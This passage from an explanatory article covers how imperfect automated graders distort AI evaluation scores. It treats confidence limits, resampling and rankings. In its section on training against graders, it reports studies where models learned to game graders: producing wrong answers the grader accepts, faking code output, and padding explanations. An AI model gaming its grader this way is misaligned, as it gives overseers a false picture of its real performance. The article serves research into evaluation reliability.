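The shared correction gives a narrow interval around a wrong estimate, and measuring the rates separately gives an interval too wide to use. *PPI++* starts from the human-labelled success rate on a sample of the system's own answers, then adjusts it using the difference in the grader's pass rate between that sample and the full set. If the grader is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate stays close to the human labels. It was the only method in the table that ranked the better model first, although its interval still misses the true gap.

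Fiedler recommends publishing $a$ and $1-f$ with their uncertainty for each system, and making a weaker claim when $a-f$ is low or differs between systems. This seems better than trying several corrections and choosing one afterwards. Even a small difference in grader quality can mislead when the systems are nearly tied. On mathematics questions, where the two models differed by 0.3 points, the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, although the measured difference in grader quality was within the margin of error.

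### How little a clean test proves

A grader that makes no errors in testing still has an unknown error rate. If the true rate is $e$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval:

$$e_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The last column below shows how much this could change the score of a system that truly succeeds on 20% of tasks, if the grader accepts all correct work.

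| Wrong submissions tested, none accepted | Upper limit on false acceptance | Highest expected score for a 20% system |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13% | 31% |
| 60 | 5% | 24% |
| 96 | 3% | 22% |

EngiWorld's audit, which rejected all 21 of its empty deliveries, would at best belong in the first row.

Even these limits are optimistic when an evaluator builds the submissions, because the cases aren't independent. Sixty transcripts with different wrong refund amounts all test the same check, so together they may provide little more information than one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, cite a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's errors on eight attempts at the same problem. With that correlation, 96 cases in groups of eight provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3% to about 14%.

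Deliberately built failure cases may also differ from the errors that systems make, and those errors vary between systems. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used a much larger set of tests to check how often wrong programs passed the original tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so a grader validated on a weak model's work may do much worse on a strong one's.

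*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) seems to report the opposite, that weaker models produce more false acceptances, but it measures the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs. Out of 100 programs, 20 correct and 4 wrong ones pass, so about 17% of passes are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs, 90 correct and 3 wrong ones pass, so about 3% of passes are wrong. Both findings can be true because the weak model writes many more wrong programs, even though the tests accept a smaller share of them.

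More tests don't help much if they are poorly chosen. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used test inputs to choose among programs for olympiad problems, and 16 inputs from the official tests worked much better than 64 random ones. To estimate a grader's error rate in use, an evaluator has to sample real submissions at random. If experts examine 60 randomly chosen passes from one system and find no mistakes, probably no more than about 5% of that system's passes are wrong.

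### Sampling until the grader accepts

So far each system has had one attempt per task. Many systems instead try repeatedly and submit the first attempt that a grader accepts, so each wrong attempt is another chance for the grader to accept a wrong answer.

If all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent, the chance that the system submits correct work within $N$ attempts is

$$S_N=\frac{pa}{q}\left(1-(1-q)^N\right)$$

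The second factor is the chance that the grader accepts something, and $pa/q$ is the share of accepted work that is correct. That share is a ceiling on success. Take an agent that is right 20% of the time, with the refund grader's usual error rates:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted submission | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 18% | 16% |
| 4 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| 10 | 98% | 52% | 46% |
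| No limit | 100% | 53% | 47% |

After ten attempts the grader reports 98% success, but nearly half of the submitted work is wrong.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes later attempts less valuable. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on one mathematics benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured solve rates. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. When a system can't solve a problem, more attempts only give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers would pass at least one of ten such attempts 89% of the time.

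Fewer attempts can be better when a grader sometimes passes wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues gave models one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty of zero to eight points for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, so a user would be better off not running them.

Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority verdict from nine calls instead of the verdict from one hardly changed success on that benchmark, but it raised success by up to 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of science questions.

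A strict grader can also lower an agent's score when the agent gets only one attempt. An agent with one try at each SWE-bench issue resolved 32.5% of the issues when every patch was submitted. Submitting only the patches that a language-model grader approved reduced this to 25.1%, because the grader blocked some correct patches.

### Training against the grader

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. If the model can produce a wrong answer that the grader accepts, training may make that error common, so $f$ rises. Suppose the 20% agent gets no better at the tasks but learns to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts 90% of the time. Its observed pass rate rises from 34% to 90%.

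In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a grader for arithmetic problems. When the grader accepted answers that were close but wrong, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about training step 50, and the model stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code with invented output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. Such a collapse can happen even if the false acceptance rate is very low at first. Random errors at moderate rates and false rejections of a particular format mostly slowed learning.

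*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked an action. There are few enough possible situations for an exact grader to work out which reasons matter. The team trained the model with a lenient grader that checked whether the stated reasons were sufficient but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The lenient grader's score ended at 0.940, while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to add irrelevant reasons, in one case citing eight when three decided the matter. Training with the exact grader raised quality to 0.871.

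Testing the grader on pairs of explanations of known quality revealed the risk before training. The lenient grader preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time. The test helped predict which kind of problem would appear, but the link between its results and the size of the damage didn't hold up in repeat experiments.

More realistic graders can have the same problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, rose sharply during training on medical and science questions, while scores from a panel of stronger graders rose much less and then levelled off.

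Models don't always learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on the same programming tasks with either the original tests or a much larger set. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time, so the errors don't average out, and they inflated the training score by 8.37 points. On new tasks, however, the main model scored only 0.2 points lower than one trained with the larger set. The share of false acceptances did not grow during training. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so the results might differ for larger models or longer training.

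Random errors seem easier to tolerate. In one set of runs from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.869. Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results by arguing that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. A model can learn to trigger a consistent mistake, unlike a random one, if it already produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

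Developers can cause a milder version of this without training a model. If they try 20 prompts and keep the one with the highest score, they may select partly for work that fools the grader. A final test with a different grader, or with people, would help reveal this.

### Which error costs more

The harm from a grader error depends on what people do when a system passes. In an agent safety test, a false acceptance hides dangerous behaviour and may lead to the release of an unsafe agent. False rejections are usually less harmful, but there can be many more of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are unsafe and the refund grader's error rates apply. The grader flags 8 of the unsafe runs and misses 2, and it also flags 99 safe runs. Having people review all 107 flagged runs makes sense, because a more lenient grader could miss more of the unsafe ones.

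The consequences of grader errors are reversed in a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer system. A pass is the worrying result in such a test, so a grader that rejects successful attacks makes the model look safer than it is.

A *regression test* reruns tasks that an earlier version passed, to check whether a change broke anything. Developers run these tests often, so false rejections waste time and lead people to ignore failures. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of correct submissions at random, a suite of 200 tasks will raise at least one false alarm in 87% of runs. False acceptances matter less for minor features, but a grader that always passes a task cannot detect when a change makes the system fail it. For the identity check on order 118, a shop should accept some false alarms, because one missed fault could send money to a stranger many times.

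In a public ranking, the size of the error from false rejections or false acceptances matters less than whether it affects all systems equally. False rejections penalise systems with unusual solutions, and false acceptances reward systems whose mistakes happen to pass. False acceptances are probably the greater danger over time, because developers competing for the top places have a reason to select whatever scores well. Fixing the grader also means regrading every system in the ranking. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company regraded all 3,751 models on its leaderboard after finding that the mathematics grading was broken.
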